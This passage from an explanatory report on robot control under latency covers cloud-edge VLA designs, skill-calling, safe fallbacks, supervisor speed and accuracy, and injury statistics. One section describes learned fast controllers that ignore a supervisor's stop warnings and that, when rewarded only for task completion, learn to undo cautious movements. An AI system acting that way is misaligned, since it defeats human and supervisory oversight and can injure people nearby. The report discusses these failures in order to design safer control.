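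The small network without a vision-language-action (VLA) model never picked up the block or took the object from the other arm. This supports keeping a large model even in tasks that need quick reactions, though the small network had only ten minutes of practice, which is very little when it starts with so much less knowledge. In the Kinetix simulator, the same type of network practised for 100,000 steps and succeeded 81.4% of the time with no delay. Real-Time EXPO-FT reached 96.2% even though its large model ran four steps late.

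*Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents CloudEdgeVLA, in which a 7-billion-parameter model on a remote server sends the robot a summary of the task rather than finished movements. A small network near the robot combines the latest summary with the current image to produce the actions, without waiting for the server.

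In training, the large model processes both a current image and one from a random earlier moment, and the system has to produce the same correct action from either. The gripper's position in an old image is a poor guide to the current action, but the goal of the task is still valid, so the large model learns to send information that stays useful for longer.

On the standard LIBERO tasks, CloudEdgeVLA succeeded 96.0% of the time without delay and 73.5% when the large model's images were a random 1 to 40 steps old (40 steps are two seconds in LIBERO). VLASH, the method that estimates the robot's future position, fell to 1.7%. That comparison probably understates how well VLASH can handle delays, because it did far better with 20-step delays in Agouzoul's tests after training for long delays.

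The current image mattered much more than the size of the network that processed it. With delays of up to ten steps, the success rate on one group of tasks was 80.6% without the current image and 94.2% with it. A much larger image encoder raised it only to 94.8%. Builders could therefore keep the fast part small without losing much performance, at least in familiar scenes.

The researchers also had a physical robot arm put a toy bear into a box. In half the trials, they moved the target by up to 10 cm while the arm was reaching. Each figure in the table comes from ten trials.

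| Added network delay | VLASH, target still / moved | CloudEdgeVLA, target still / moved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% / 90% | 100% / 90% |
| 400 ms | 60% / 30% | 90% / 90% |
| 1,000 ms | 0% / 0% | 80% / 70% |

The "small" part of the system ran on a workstation with an RTX 5080, a desktop graphics card, so the test does not show that this part could run on board a robot. Peng, Ma and colleagues write that a long disconnection can invalidate even the task summary, and that a deployed robot still needs a local fallback.

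### Calling skills directly

In *HomeBody* (2026), the large model GPT-6 Astra chooses each step by directly calling one of the robot's skills, which are ready-made routines for one kind of movement. The fast software only carries out the chosen step.

*HumanCLAW* (2026) uses a similar design for a humanoid body. For a task such as finding a sofa and sitting on it, a vision-language model receives the current camera image and a short written history of its decisions. It picks one skill from a fixed set and assigns it a number. A separate motion generator turns the skill and number into less than a second of movement. The loop then repeats, so the vision-language model can revise its decision before the body has moved far.

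This design makes full use of a large model's general knowledge and is easy to inspect because each decision is a named skill. Its safety depends heavily on how long each skill runs. With the half-minute delays that Du and colleagues measured, Astra couldn't interrupt a bad grasp. Each skill would therefore need its own rules for stopping, which would serve much the same purpose as the simple controller in Simplex.

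### When the fast part ignores the slow part

A supervisor's correct warning is useless if the fast controller does not respond to it. In the LIBERO-Plus tests, several VLAs kept doing the task they had been trained on even when the instruction named a different object. If a supervisor told such a VLA in words to put the kettle down, the robot might keep pouring.

Training can make this worse. A fast network rewarded only for finishing the task may learn to undo cautious movements that the slow model proposed. Real-Time EXPO-FT limits how far the edit network can change each action, which keeps the robot close to the VLA's plan. But the same limit could prevent a large correction when that plan has become dangerous, for example if someone puts a hand where the gripper is about to close.

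A stop command should therefore bypass the learned controller. In Simplex, the switching rule disconnects the capable controller, so stopping does not depend on that controller following the command. Builders can do the same for a VLA by giving the supervisor a separate way to trigger the fallback.

### When no fallback is safe

All of these designs are much weaker without a safe action to switch to. Suppose a care robot is lifting a patient out of bed when its supervisor detects that the patient is slipping. The patient may keep slipping if the robot freezes, and will fall if it lets go. The safest action is probably to lower the patient back onto the bed, but to do that the robot must detect where the bed is, how the patient is lying and whether anyone has moved a chair into the way.

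A car travelling at 110 km/h on a motorway covers 92 m during three seconds of reasoning. If it stops in its lane, it risks being hit from behind. Pulling over requires a free hard shoulder and working sensors on that side, so this fallback may need the same perception that has just failed.

AESOP suggests a partial solution in which the machine makes sure it has a safe way out before starting anything risky. The care robot could begin a lift only if it can return the patient to the bed from every point in the movement, and the car could keep to the lane next to the hard shoulder when its sensors are unreliable. These precautions make the machine slower or less useful, and some tasks have no such escape route. For example, a robot carrying someone down a staircase may be several seconds from either end.

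### Supervisors also trade accuracy for speed

Splitting a machine into a fast controller and a slower supervisor shifts some of the pressure for speed onto the supervisor. *Action- and Language-Conditioned Video Assessment for Embodied Control* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) measured this with ALVA, a system that scores a simulated household robot's progress from video. A vision-language model uses the images and the commands the robot carried out to describe what changed, then compares that description with the instruction.

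Gemini 1.5 Pro took about 25 s to describe the video. Smaller models were faster but less accurate. The models tested, which also included GPT-4o, date from 2024, so the 25 s figure is weak evidence of how long current supervisors take. ER 2's results on key moments suggest that the trade-off between speed and accuracy is now much smaller for some tasks.

When ALVA marked an attempt as complete, it was right 99.5% of the time, but it recognised only 63.8% of the successful attempts. A supervisor with these error rates would seldom let a robot move on too early, but it would often make the robot repeat finished work, which can be dangerous if the step is pouring hot water. Kim and colleagues used ALVA to score whole attempts for training, and they consider it unsuitable for rapid control.

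A supervisor can also save time by processing fewer images. ALVA was most accurate when it described 20 images at a time, but the researchers used 10 when training the robot's controller, to reduce computation. Supervising a robot live creates the same pressure to process fewer images, and a person may walk into view between them.

### Task success and injuries

The trials of Real-Time EXPO-FT and CloudEdgeVLA counted completed tasks, as did the earlier experiments with moving targets. Both systems' higher success rates are good evidence that fast corrections help with delay, but not that these corrections prevent injuries.

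Small trials cannot measure rare injuries. If nobody is hurt in $n$ independent trials, the true injury rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ (at 95% confidence). For 120 trials, that is one injury in 40 attempts. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) notes that a robot that gets 99% of its 10,000 daily movements right still makes 100 mistakes a day. To show that fewer than one movement in a million injures someone, that robot would have to work for about 300 days without an injury.

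Tests of whether robots stop near people come closer to measuring safety, because robots do hurt people by failing to stop. To estimate how many injuries a supervisor prevents, researchers would need to record how often the robot fails to stop, how close the person gets and how hard any contact is. They would also need to test the same robot with a simple distance monitor instead of a reasoning model, since the monitor might prevent most of those injuries by itself.
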